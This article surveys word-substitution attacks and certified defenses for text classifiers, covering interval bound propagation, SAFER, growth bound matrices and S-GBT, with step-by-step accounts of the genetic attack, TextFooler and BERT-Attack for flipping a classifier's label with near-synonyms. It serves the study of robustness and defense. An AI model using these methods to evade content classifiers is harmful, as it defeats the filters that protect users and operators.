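# Fixed synonym lists in certified text defenses and contextual substitutes in attacks

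## What is a word-substitution guarantee, and where does its synonym list come from?

A text classifier is a program that labels a piece of text, for example by marking a film review as positive or negative, or an email as spam or not spam. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and small changes in wording can change their output. An adversarial example is a text that someone has altered so that the classifier gets it wrong, although a human reader would still give it the original label. A word-substitution guarantee is a proof that replacing words in a given text with synonyms from a given list cannot change the classifier's answer.

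Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) give a typical case in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. A network rated a review that complained of "terrible acting, terrible plot" as negative, with 78% confidence. After they changed "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters", the network rated the review positive. Sometimes changing one word is enough, as *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) shows with a review that a network labelled negative when the writer had "finally found" a worse movie, and positive when the writer had "finally discovered" one. Large language models have the same weakness. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which replacing "thoughtful" with "polite" in a comment about an airline changes a model's verdict.

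*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) sorts attacks by whether they change characters, words or whole sentences, and notes that a spelling checker easily detects character changes. Synonym swaps produce only some of the possible paraphrases of a text, and *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) describes them as easier than general paraphrasing. A proof about synonym swaps therefore does not cover most rewordings, whatever list it uses.

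### Testing and proving

Researchers usually measure a classifier's resistance by attacking it. An attack searches through altered versions of a text until one changes the classifier's answer or the search reaches its limit. A failed search is weak evidence of resistance, because a better search might succeed. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, warn that defenses supported only by failed attacks can create a "false sense of security".

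For a very short text, one can check every variant an attacker could produce. Huang and colleagues take the sentence "you've seen them a million times" and an attacker who may make up to three typing errors, each replacing a character with a neighbour on the keyboard. They count 2,951 variants. A computer can run the classifier on all of them, and if the answer never changes, this proves that no attack of this kind can succeed on this sentence.

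Checking every variant of a text quickly becomes impractical when words have synonyms. A ten-word sentence with two synonyms for each word has three options at every position, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 variants. With eight synonyms per word, the count is 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion, and with 33 such words it passes 10³¹. The median film review in IMDB, a standard collection of 50,000 reviews, has about 10³¹ variants under the list that Jia and colleagues used, and their largest count was 10²⁷¹. A proof for texts like these has to cover all the variants without listing them. One method is interval bound propagation, which carries lower and upper limits through the network.

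The exact statement needs a little notation. Let x be a text with words x₁, x₂, … , x_L. The substitution set S(x, i) contains the words that may stand at position i, including the original word xᵢ. The texts that these sets generate are

B(x) = { x′ : x′ᵢ ∈ S(x, i) for every position i },

and their number is the product of the sizes of the sets. A certificate for a classifier f at x is a proof that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B(x). Some methods give this proof exactly and others with a stated probability. Where a certificate exists, B(x) is the certified set of x.

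Robust accuracy is the share of test texts on which the classifier gives the right label for every member of B(x). Nobody can compute it directly for long texts, so researchers bracket it with two numbers they can compute. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate. It is a lower bound, because a proof method can fail to certify a text that is in fact safe. Accuracy under attack is the share that the classifier still labels correctly after a particular attack. It is an upper bound as long as the attack stays inside B(x), because the search may have missed a variant that the classifier mislabels.

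The gap between the two can be tiny or enormous. Jia and colleagues measured both on 1,000 IMDB test reviews for a convolutional network, a small architecture common at the time:

| Training method | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| Extra training texts with random synonym swaps | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| Training aimed at the certificate | 74.2% | 75.0% |

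In the last row, the two bounds narrow robust accuracy to within a percentage point, but in the middle row it could be almost anything up to 35%. Obtaining the certificate lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

Recent papers do not always distinguish certified accuracy from accuracy under attack. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) report 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" for a network that sorts questions from Yahoo! Answers into ten topics. According to their results table, this figure is accuracy under one attack, counted only over texts that the network labelled correctly before the attack. The network labels 63.3% of unaltered test texts correctly, and certified accuracy over all texts cannot exceed that. Counted over all texts, accuracy under attack is about 57%, which is still only an upper bound on certified accuracy, not a proven result. In *Bridging Robustness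 and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) also describe accuracy under attack as certified, reporting 84.3% on IMDB.

### Word vectors and the problem of opposites

All of these numbers depend on which synonyms S(x, i) contains. Most researchers take synonyms from word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, often of 300 numbers. A program computes these vectors from large amounts of text so that words with similar surroundings get similar vectors. Researchers usually use GloVe, a set of vectors from 2014. A word's candidate synonyms are its nearest neighbours among these vectors.

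The trouble is that opposites have similar surroundings too. Almost any sentence about an expensive restaurant still makes sense with an inexpensive one. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, ran into this while building dialogue systems, where a program that confuses cheap with expensive recommends the wrong restaurants. Their remedy, counter-fitting, moves the vectors after the original training. These are the nearest neighbours in GloVe before and after:

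| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| east | west, north, south, southeast, northeast | eastward, eastern, easterly |
| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |
| British | American, Australian, Britain, European, England | Brits, London, BBC, UK, Britain |

The procedure starts from two collections of word pairs, 12,802 pairs of antonyms and 31,828 pairs of synonyms. The synonyms come from a paraphrase database called PPDB. The antonyms come from PPDB and from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English that groups words into sets of synonyms. With d for the distance between two vectors (one minus the cosine of the angle between them), counter-fitting minimises the sum of three costs:

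- for each antonym pair, max(0, 1 − d), which pushes opposites apart until their vectors stand at right angles;
- for each synonym pair, d itself, which pulls the two words together;
- for each pair of words that were close neighbours in the original space, max(0, d_new − d_old), which keeps old neighbourhoods from drifting apart.

The run takes under two minutes on a laptop. Mrkšić and colleagues tested the result on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people ranked by similarity of meaning. The rank correlation between GloVe and the human ranking rose from 0.41 to 0.58. Using only WordNet's antonyms raised it to 0.52, and using only PPDB's synonyms raised it to 0.46, so separating antonyms improved the correlation more than bringing synonyms together.

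A correlation of 0.58 is still well below the 0.78 that an average human annotator reaches, and the table shows some of the remaining errors. For example, "afford" cannot replace "expensive", and "BBC" cannot replace "British". Any adjustment of this kind also leaves each word with one vector, whatever sentence it appears in, so "cheap" has the same neighbours in a text about prices as in one about bad jokes.

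### How the standard list came about

Most certified defenses use a synonym list that began as part of an attack. Alzantot and colleagues designed the attack to fool classifiers using only the labels and confidence scores they return. Their procedure picks a word at random, favouring words with many neighbours and skipping common articles and prepositions. It takes the word's eight nearest neighbours in counter-fitted GloVe and discards any at a distance greater than 0.5. It then scores the remaining candidates in their immediate context with a language model, a program that estimates how probable a sequence of words is, and keeps the four best. Of those four, it inserts the one that moves the classifier furthest towards the wrong label.

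The attack uses this step within a genetic algorithm, which starts with 60 altered versions of the text. In each round, it randomly selects pairs of versions, favoring those that come closer to fooling the classifier. It combines each pair by choosing words at random from the two, then alters one more word in the result. It stops when a version succeeds or after 20 rounds. On 1,000 IMDB reviews that the target network had classified correctly, the attack was allowed to change at most 20% of the words. It succeeded 97% of the time and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Applying the single-word step greedily, without the genetic search, succeeded 52% of the time.

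Alzantot and colleagues also asked 20 volunteers to judge the altered reviews. The volunteers gave them the original label in 92.3% of responses, which is good evidence that these swaps rarely reverse a review's sentiment. The evidence that the swaps preserve the rest of a review's meaning is weaker. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), the volunteers rated the pairs of original and altered text at 2.23 on average. The researchers describe this as a small difference, but it is not far from the midpoint of 2.5.

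Jia and colleagues changed this attack's word source so that they could prove a theorem about it. In the original attack, the permitted words depended on the changes already made, so changing one word could allow or forbid changes to others, and a word could move step by step away from its first meaning. Jia and colleagues instead computed the sets in advance from the original text and allowed one replacement per position. They kept a language-model filter at test time, under which a neighbour stays in S(x, i) only if inserting it lowers the log-probability of the surrounding words by no more than 5. This filter depends on the sentence, but it can only remove words from the list. The list is fixed in the sense that every word the certificate covers is one of the eight neighbours, which are determined before any attack from the original word alone.

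Of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, 24,389 have no neighbour within the limits, so the certificate covers no substitution for nearly half the vocabulary. Common words are more likely to have neighbours, but many words in a review can still have none. IMDB reviews average 229 words. If a review of that length has 10³¹ variants, more than half of its words have no substitute. Each position with a substitute at least doubles the number of variants, and 2¹⁰³ is about 10³¹, so at most about 103 positions can have one.

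As a shortcut, Jia and colleagues also tried merging all words connected through a chain of neighbours, so that the classifier would treat them as one word. This put 19,122 words into a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A near-synonym of a word's near-synonym is not always close in meaning to the original word, so whoever builds a synonym list has to choose where to stop.

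Other papers set different limits on the synonym list. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) presents a defense whose certificate comes from random word substitutions. It accepts every word with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, with no cap of eight, using GloVe vectors that were counter-fitted and processed further. *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents a defense without a certificate that accepts every word within distance 0.5, also with no cap.

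WordNet is the main alternative to vectors. Ren and colleagues (2019) used its synonyms to build PWWS, a widely used attack, in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. Where a vector method has one vector per word, WordNet lists synonyms separately for each meaning, so someone has to decide which meaning applies. *SemAttack* (2022) collects the synonyms for all the meanings and keeps only those with the most frequent part of speech in the collection. This list therefore also depends on the word alone, and a word used as a noun in the sentence can receive verbs if most of its collected synonyms are verbs. Percentages that researchers obtain with different lists measure different things, and a text certified under one list may not be certified under another.

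Bouri and Saoud in 2025, and Bouri and colleagues in June 2026, still use the 2018 settings of eight neighbours within a distance of 0.5. CluCERT, which certifies large language models, combines WordNet with embedding similarity. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) present a new attack, a genetic algorithm that again draws its replacements from GloVe.

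### An attacker with other words

Many attackers have switched to taking substitute words from masked language models, which are neural networks trained to predict hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the best-known example. Given "The film had ___ acting", such a model returns a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and the probabilities change when the rest of the sentence changes. "Terrible" will probably rank high, and so will "great", because the model estimates how well a word fits the gap, regardless of whether it keeps the original meaning. BERT-Attack and related methods take their replacement words from these predictions.

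A contextual substitute is a word that a language model generates based on the rest of the sentence. Alzantot and colleagues used a language model only to remove candidates from a list of neighbours, whereas a masked language model generates the candidates itself, without a list. Some of these candidates will also be in the defender's list. Out-of-list words are substitutes that an attacker uses but that are missing from the defender's list. An attacker can also find them without a model. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to change words in a text while watching a sentiment classifier's response, and the workers produced many adversarial examples with substitutions that kept the meaning.

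Researchers who build certified defenses have recognized this problem. In 2020, Ye and colleagues listed the "out-of-list attack" as future work. Bouri and Saoud object that most certified defenses assume access to the attacker's synonyms although "adversaries are not restricted in their choice of synonyms", and Bouri and colleagues call the assumption "often unrealistic in practice". Yet both Bouri papers define their own goal as keeping the model's answer unchanged when words are replaced from a list of nearest neighbours.

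The certificate holds for every x′ in B(x), a set the defender chooses. Substituting even one word from outside the list puts the text outside B(x), where the certificate doesn't apply. An attacker who uses such words can therefore push accuracy under attack below certified accuracy without contradicting the certificate. The practical value of a guarantee over a fixed list depends on how often attackers find words outside the list, whether the defended classifier resists those words anyway, and whether the altered text keeps its original meaning.

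## How does a defense turn a synonym list into a proof?

The usual way to prove something about every text in B(x) is to work out how far the listed words can move the classifier's output, and then to check that this is not far enough to change the answer. A toy classifier shows how this works. It gives each word a weight, adds up the weights in a text and labels the text positive if the sum is above 0. The text is "fine film", and the list allows two substitutes for each word:

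| Position | Allowed words and their weights | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fine 1.2, good 1.0, decent 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | film 0.1, movie 0.0, picture −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

Three options at each of two positions make nine texts. The lowest score among them is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, for "decent picture". Since 0.2 is above 0, all nine texts are positive. This proof takes two minima and one addition. With 100 such positions, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ texts, but the proof only requires adding up 100 minima.

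"Passable" is not on the list. If its weight is −0.6, "passable film" scores −0.5 and the classifier labels it negative. This does not contradict the proof, because "passable film" is not one of the nine texts the proof covers. The list determines which words each minimum is taken over, and for the first position those were only "fine", "good" and "decent". If "passable" were on the list, that minimum would be −0.6, the lowest possible sum would be −0.8, and there would be no certificate.

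### Boxes around word vectors

Interval bound propagation does the same kind of calculation for every number inside a neural network. Jia and colleagues start from the word vectors. Write φ(w)ⱼ for the j-th number in the vector of the word w. For each position i in the text and each j, they compute a lower and an upper limit:

ℓᵢⱼ = min φ(w)ⱼ and uᵢⱼ = max φ(w)ⱼ, over all words w in S(x, i).

Together, the limits for one position describe the smallest axis-aligned box that contains the vectors of all the listed words. The rest of the proof uses these limits and not the list itself, so a different list changes the proof only by changing the boxes.

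The calculation then goes through the network one operation at a time. For each operation there is a rule that turns limits on the inputs into limits on the result:

- **Weighted sums.** Most of a network consists of sums of the form a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + b, with fixed weights a and a fixed number b. Such a sum is largest when every z with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every z with a negative weight is at its lower limit. If s lies between 0.4 and 1.2 and t between −0.2 and 0.1, then 2s − 3t lies between 0.5 and 3.0.
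- **Activation functions.** Between the sums, a network applies simple functions such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0. These functions never fall as their input rises, so it is enough to apply them to the two limits.
- **Products.** Some networks multiply two numbers that both depend on the text. The extremes of the product are then among the four products of the limits. For numbers in [−1, 2] and [3, 4], these are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the product lies in [−4, 8].
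- **Softmax.** This function turns a set of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. A share is largest when its own score is at the upper limit and all the other scores are at their lower limits.

Earlier work on images had supplied the rules for sums and activation functions. Jia and colleagues added rules for products and softmax, which they needed for two kinds of network common in language processing. An LSTM reads a text word by word and multiplies its stored information by "gates" that control what it keeps. An attention layer uses products and a softmax to set each word's weight.

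The limits at the end of the network apply to its output. If the network labels a review positive when a single score is above 0, a lower limit above 0 proves that no combination of listed words can make the label negative. The same rules give an upper limit on the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, which grows as the network's answer moves away from the right label.

The limits are always valid, but they can be wider than necessary. Suppose a position has two allowed words with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the next layer adds the two numbers in each vector. The sum is 1 for both words. But the box runs from 0 to 1 in each direction, so it also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), which belong to neither word, and the calculated limits on the sum are 0 and 2. If the network needs a sum above 0.5 to keep its answer, the text is safe but the method fails to certify it. This excess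 width can grow from layer to layer, because the widths of the input intervals add up in a weighted sum and never cancel.

### Training on the bound

For a network trained in the ordinary way, the slack is so large that Jia and colleagues could certify almost no reviews. They therefore made the limits part of the training and minimised

(1 − κ) · loss + κ · (upper limit on the loss),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the worst case counts. For IMDB, they raised it gradually from 0 to 0.8. The upper limit comes from the boxes, so the list shapes the network itself as well as the later proof. During training, they used all the neighbours of each word and left out the language-model filter that they apply at test time.

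Jia and colleagues also started with boxes of zero size and let them grow to full size during training. Starting at full size lowered certified accuracy by about five percentage points on the development reviews, which were set aside for adjusting the method. Changing the word vectors mattered much more. They passed each GloVe vector through a small trainable layer before drawing the box, so training could move synonyms into narrower boxes. When they left this layer out, or drew the box before applying it, no convolutional network got above 52.2% certified accuracy on the same reviews, compared with 72.5% for the full method.

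Training on the bound gave the convolutional network its certified accuracy of 74.2% on IMDB but lowered its accuracy on unaltered reviews somewhat. The network labelled only 86% of its training reviews correctly, so overfitting does not explain the drop, and making the network deeper or wider did not help. An LSTM reached only 63.0% certified accuracy, probably because it processes a review one word at a time and the intervals widen over those steps.

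Certificates are also quick to compute, taking 5 seconds for 1,000 reviews, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours. Where the attack still succeeded, the network had usually had limited confidence in the right label before the attack. Its confidence had exceeded 70% in only 14% of these cases, compared with 92% for the ordinary network.

Training on a fixed list can lead a network to rely on words that have no listed substitutes, because these words have boxes of zero width and relying on them can raise certified accuracy. Jia and colleagues saw this problem with words outside the 50,000-word vocabulary of the counter-fitted vectors. They consider relying on these words a legitimate way to achieve high certified accuracy but not real robustness, and they deleted all such words from the reviews before giving them to the network.

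The deletion does not affect the 24,389 vocabulary words that have no neighbours, and the same incentive presumably applies to them. A network that relies on these words would be easier to attack with substitutes for them, but Jia and colleagues attacked their networks only with words from the list.

### Corners instead of boxes

Huang and colleagues applied interval bound propagation to text at the same time. They assume that an attacker changes at most δ words, for example three. A box around every position would needlessly allow all the words to change at once, so they use a shape with one corner for the original text and one for each text that differs from it by a single substitution. To cover δ substitutions, they move each of the other corners δ times as far from the original.

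A short calculation shows why this is enough. Let x stand for the vectors of the original text, and suppose that two substitutions at different positions shift these vectors by d₁ and d₂. The altered text is then

x + d₁ + d₂ = ½(x + 2d₁) + ½(x + 2d₂),

which is the point halfway between two of the corners. A weighted sum always takes its highest and lowest values at corners. It is therefore enough to send each corner through the first layer, note the lowest and highest results, and continue with intervals from there. In this version, the list enters the proof as the set of corners.

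Huang and colleagues took their synonyms from PPDB, a paraphrase database, and kept those with a matching part of speech. They tested on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of single sentences from film reviews. The sentences are short and the list is small, so no test sentence had more than 5,136 variants with up to three changed words, and they could run every variant to measure robust accuracy exactly. Robust accuracy was 76.5% for the network trained on the bound and 69.8% for an ordinary network.

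The gap is small because the list gives an attacker few substitutions to choose from. When the permitted changes were typing errors instead of synonyms, a sentence could have up to 1.4 million variants, and the ordinary network's robust accuracy was only 10.3%. Huang and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which adds altered texts found by an attack to the training data. Against typing errors, the resulting network's accuracy was 74.9% under attack but only 25.8% when every variant was checked. The network trained on the bound still scored 73.1%. A certificate is therefore most useful when the set of permitted changes is large, which is also when it is hardest to obtain.

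They also found that a network's input vectors affect the proof. Counter-fitted vectors bring the corners closer together than GloVe vectors do, which narrows the intervals. With these vectors, the method could certify up to 33.2% more of the examples. Jia and colleagues used counter-fitted vectors only to choose the synonyms and gave their networks ordinary GloVe vectors.

### Random replacements that overlap

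All the networks in these experiments were small. Huang and colleagues expected the intervals to become looser in deeper networks, and even the smaller version of BERT has twelve layers. BERT also splits many words into pieces, which does not suit a method that needs one vector per word. SAFER, the defense of Ye and colleagues, avoids both problems by using only the network's outputs. It classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and takes the most frequent answer, a technique called randomized smoothing.

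SAFER's proof uses two sets of words for each word x. The synonym list S(x) holds the words an attacker may substitute for x, and the replacement set P(x) holds the words the defense draws from at random. To classify a text, SAFER replaces each word with a random member of its replacement set, runs the network on the result, and repeats this many times. The certificate applies to the vote over all these runs, not to the network on its own.

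Suppose an attacker changes "fine" to "good". SAFER then draws a word from P(good) instead of P(fine). If each set has 100 words and they share 90, each shared word is as likely to be drawn as before. Only the other 10 draws in 100 can lead to a different text, so the probability of any label changes by at most 0.1.

The argument for several words is similar. SAFER draws each replacement independently, so the share of random texts that could have come from either version is the product of the overlaps. The texts in this share contribute the same votes before and after the attack. The remaining texts might, in the worst case, all change the vote in the attacker's favour. For each word x, let q(x) be the smallest overlap between its replacement set and that of any listed synonym:

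q(x) = min |P(x) ∩ P(x′)| / |P(x)|, over all x′ in S(x).

If an attacker may change R words, the probability of any label can shift by at most

1 − q₁ · q₂ · … · q_R,

where the q's are the R smallest overlaps in the text. The list enters this proof through the minimum in q(x), which runs over listed synonyms and no other words.

With an overlap of 0.9 and three changed words, a label's vote share can shift by at most 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. The leading label may lose that much while the runner-up gains the same amount, so the lead must exceed 0.542. A vote of 80% to 20% meets this condition, but 75% to 25% does not. Ye and colleagues also prove that these limits are the tightest possible given only the two vote shares, because some classifier with the same shares reaches them.

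In practice, one can only estimate the vote shares, so Ye and colleagues run the network on 5,000 random copies of each text and accept a 1% risk of wrongly certifying it. With two labels, their formula adds a margin of about 0.046, which raises the necessary lead in the example to about 0.59.

If each changed word has an overlap of 0.9, the requirement becomes impossible to meet at just seven changed words. The largest shift is then 0.52, so the leading label would need a lead of more than 1.04, and no lead can exceed 1. Ye and colleagues let the attacker change every word in a review of any length, and their certificates are still possible because most of the overlaps can be exactly 1.

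This follows from how they build the replacement sets. They group together all words that a chain of synonyms connects. If a group has at most 100 words, each word in it gets the whole group as its replacement set. A word and its synonym then have identical sets, and swapping them changes nothing. In a larger group, each word gets the 100 members nearest to it, and only there can the overlap fall below 1. The limit of 100 is a compromise, as the results for a convolutional network on IMDB show:

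| Largest size of a replacement set | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Small sets overlap too little to certify many texts. Very large sets overlap almost completely, but the random words damage the text so much that the network can no longer classify it accurately.

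A single word from outside the list, anywhere in the text, can make the bound uninformative. A word's replacement set stays within its own group, so if no chain of synonyms links "passable" to "fine", their replacement sets share no words. Their overlap is then 0, which makes the whole product 0 and the largest possible shift 1. Any two probabilities differ by at most 1, so the bound rules nothing out.

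For words on the list, SAFER certified 81.16% of the IMDB test reviews with a convolutional network, compared with 79.74% for interval bound propagation, the method of Jia and colleagues. Jia and colleagues reported a lower figure for their method in their own experiments. Part of the difference between the two papers' figures may come from their synonym lists, which were built differently. With BERT, SAFER certified 87.35%, and the other methods in the comparison could not certify BERT.

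Certified accuracy was much lower on a collection of Amazon reviews with five possible labels than on IMDB, at 24.92% for SAFER and 14.00% for the method of Jia and colleagues, both with convolutional networks. With more labels, the top label is less likely to have a large lead, so high certified accuracy on IMDB may not carry over to harder tasks.

Ye and colleagues also attacked an undefended BERT with TextFooler, a 2020 attack that takes its synonyms from counter-fitted vectors. Accuracy fell from 91% to 20.1%. They conclude that SAFER's accuracy under attack must be at least its certified accuracy of 87.35%. That conclusion holds only if every word the attack substitutes is on SAFER's own list, and an attack that uses a different list can push accuracy far below that figure. Some other smoothing methods hide random words instead of replacing them as SAFER does, and their certificates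 need no synonym list.

### Limits on slopes

Later methods return to the inside of the network and bound how steeply its output can change. In July 2025, Bouri and Saoud proposed growth bound matrices. The matrix M has one row for each output of a network and one column for each input number. Its entry Mᵢⱼ is an upper limit on the slope of output i with respect to input j, and it has to hold for every input in the permitted range. If a substitution shifts the input numbers by δ₁, δ₂ and so on, output i can change by at most

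Mᵢ₁|δ₁| + Mᵢ₂|δ₂| + …

This follows from the mean value theorem. Along the straight line from the old input to the new one, the change in the output equals the slope at some point times the length of the step, and M limits the slope at every point.

In the toy example, each word contributes one number and all the slopes are 1. "Fine film" scores 1.3. The listed words can shift the first number by at most 0.8, from "fine" to "decent", and the second by at most 0.3, from "film" to "picture", so the score cannot fall below 1.3 − 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.2, the same limit as before. The list determines how large these shifts can be. "Passable", which is not on the list, would shift the first number by 1.8, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

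Bouri and Saoud still take their list from nearest neighbours in GloVe. They get the entries of M directly from the trained weights for a convolutional network, and by carrying intervals through the gates for an LSTM, much as in interval bound propagation. They add the sum of M's entries to the training loss, which pushes the network towards gentler slopes. On IMDB, this lowered the sum from about 10,475 to 4,010 for the convolutional network.

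Their penalty does not depend on the synonym list, whereas Jia and colleagues train on boxes built from it. Gentler slopes might therefore help against words that are not on the list, if their vectors lie close to that of the original word. A guarantee would still need a limit on how far the vector can shift. Training is also faster than with interval bound propagation. For an LSTM that reads the text in both directions, each pass through the IMDB training data took 25 seconds instead of almost five minutes.

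These slopes do not yet amount to a certificate. That requires combining M with the shifts the list allows, following the result through the final classification layer, and checking whether the leading label keeps the highest score. Bouri and Saoud do not report how many test texts pass this check.

For the two-way LSTM, they also compute M only for the last step in each reading direction. A change to a word in the middle of a review reaches that step through all the steps in between, so a proof about the whole review would also have to bound those steps.

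In June 2026, Bouri and colleagues extended the method with S-GBT, short for Smooth Growth Bound Tensor. It adds limits on how quickly the slopes themselves change, that is, on the second derivatives. With Tᵢⱼₖ as the limit for output i and the pair of inputs j and k, the change in output i is at most

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|.

For a given network with a given M, the new bound is never tighter than the old one and is usually looser, although they present it as giving tighter certified robustness. The first sum is the complete old bound, and the second sum is never negative. If the shifts are 0.2 and 0.1, the slope limits are 0.5 and 2, and all the second-derivative limits are 1, the old bound is 0.3 and the new one is 0.345.

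A second-order bound could improve on the old one if it used the network's actual slopes at the original text. The proof replaces these with M, the largest slopes anywhere, and so loses that advantage. Penalising T during training may still produce a more resistant network. The neighbour list is the same as in the 2025 paper and again enters through the shifts. Bouri and colleagues report no certified accuracy either, so the evidence for both methods consists of tests under attack.

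### What the attack tests show

Both papers use the genetic attack, PWWS and PSO. PSO (particle swarm optimisation) searches many combinations of substitutes at once and takes its words from HowNet, a dictionary that breaks word meanings down into small units. On IMDB, the convolutional network with growth bound matrices scored 76.3% under PWWS, 76.6% under the genetic attack and 84.3% under PSO. A network trained with an older method, interval bound propagation, scored about 76% under each attack. On unaltered reviews, the newer network scored 90.2% and the older one 81.7%. But the older method provides certificates for most of the reviews it gets right, while a stronger attack could lower the newer network's scores.

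Bouri and Saoud also put BERT in front of their networks and attacked the combination with TextFooler. On 500 IMDB reviews, the combination scored 90.6%, compared with 10.3% for an undefended BERT. This result is even further from a proof, because BERT computes each word's vector from the whole text, so one substitution can shift the vectors at every position. A certificate would need limits on all those shifts, but the growth bound matrix covers only the network after BERT.

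For S-GBT, Bouri and colleagues report higher accuracy under attack than for growth bound matrices in every comparison, but only over texts that the network labelled correctly beforehand. The figures that they repeat for growth bound matrices come from the 2025 paper, which describes its test texts as a random sample. Multiplying S-GBT's figures by its accuracy on unaltered texts puts the two on roughly the same footing. Under PSO, this gives:

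| Network and data | Growth bound matrices | S-GBT as reported | S-GBT over all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, IMDB | 84.3% | 92.3% | about 73% |
| Two-way LSTM, IMDB | 84.3% | 92.4% | about 82% |
| Convolutional, Yahoo! Answers | 67.3% | 90.7% | about 57% |
| Two-way LSTM, Yahoo! Answers | 68.6% | 89.8% | about 60% |

If the 2025 figures count all sampled texts, S-GBT is worse than its predecessor in all four cases. The same calculation also ranks S-GBT below its predecessor under PWWS and the genetic attack. The reported gain of 23.4 percentage points on Yahoo! Answers would then be a loss of about 10 points.

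The papers also leave unclear how far these attacks went beyond the defender's list. Both give the eight GloVe neighbours as their experimental setting, but they also describe PWWS as choosing words from WordNet and PSO from HowNet. The tests included some out-of-list words if the attacks could use those dictionaries freely, but none if the neighbour list restricted them. Either way, every attack in the two papers takes its words from a dictionary or fixed word vectors rather than from a masked language model.

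## How do attacks choose substitutes with a masked language model?

A word-substitution attack selects which words to change and what to replace them with. Two widely used attacks, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, select the words to change in nearly the same way, but TextFooler looks up replacements in a fixed list, while BERT-Attack takes them from BERT's predictions for the text being attacked.

### TextFooler and its list

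Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, built TextFooler for an attacker who can send texts to a classifier and see its confidence scores but not its internals. The attack measures each word's importance by deleting it and recording how far the correct label's score falls. It then goes through the words from most to least important, skipping stop words (very common words such as "the" and "when").

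For each word, TextFooler collects up to 50 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted vectors, all with a cosine similarity above 0.7. It drops those with a different part of speech and those that change the sentence's meaning too much by an automatic measure. Then it runs the classifier on the sentence with each remaining substitute. If any of these versions change the label, the attack ends with the one most similar to the original. If none do, the attack keeps the substitute that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next position.

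A list of fifty neighbours is much longer than the list of eight that Jia and colleagues certify, but it is fixed in the same sense, because the filters only remove words from it.

The automatic measure uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns a whole text into one vector. The attack requires the cosine similarity between the vectors of the original and altered texts to exceed a threshold. Most attacks with masked language models apply the same test, but the threshold varies between papers.

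### BERT-Attack step by step

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses the original BERT, which still predicts words, to attack a copy that has been fine-tuned (trained further) for a task such as sorting reviews.

To follow a run, take the review "The film had terrible acting" and suppose that the classifier gives the label "negative" a score of 0.95. BERT-Attack replaces one word at a time with a mask, the marker that stands for a hidden word, and runs the classifier again. The importance of a word w is the drop in the correct label's score:

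I(w) = o(S) − o(S with w masked),

where S is the text and o is the score. If masking "terrible" lowers the score to 0.55, its importance is 0.40. If masking "acting" lowers it only to 0.90, its importance is 0.05. The attack works down this ranking and may change only a set share of the words.

Next, the attack runs the original BERT once on the text and takes the K most probable words at each position. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) set K to 48 and let BERT-Attack change up to 40% of the words when they compared it with their own attack in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*. The candidates for "terrible" might include "horrible", "bad", "great" and "the". BERT-Attack removes stop words such as "the" and, for sentiment tasks, uses a dictionary to remove antonyms such as "great".

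The attack then tries the remaining candidates on the classifier and stops as soon as one changes the label. Suppose the classifier's score for the negative label is 0.93 with "horrible" and 0.70 with "bad". Neither score is below 0.5, so the attack keeps "bad", which has the lower score, and moves on to "acting". If replacing "acting" with "performances" lowers the score to 0.45, the classifier labels the review positive and the attack succeeds. This search is greedy because it never reconsiders "bad".

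BERT splits rare words into pieces and predicts pieces rather than whole words. With K candidates per piece, a word in t pieces has K^t possible replacements, so a three-piece word has 110,592 when K = 48. BERT-Attack ranks these combinations by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, and keeps the best K. This step adds little to the attack, since accuracy under attack on Yelp, a collection of business reviews, rose only from 5.1% to 7.1% when Li, Ma and colleagues skipped the split words.

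The order in which an attack replaces words affects how well it works. On MNLI, a task in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, the classifier's accuracy under attack was 7.9% when the attack started with the most important words, 20.2% when it took words in random order, and 27.2% when it started with the least important.

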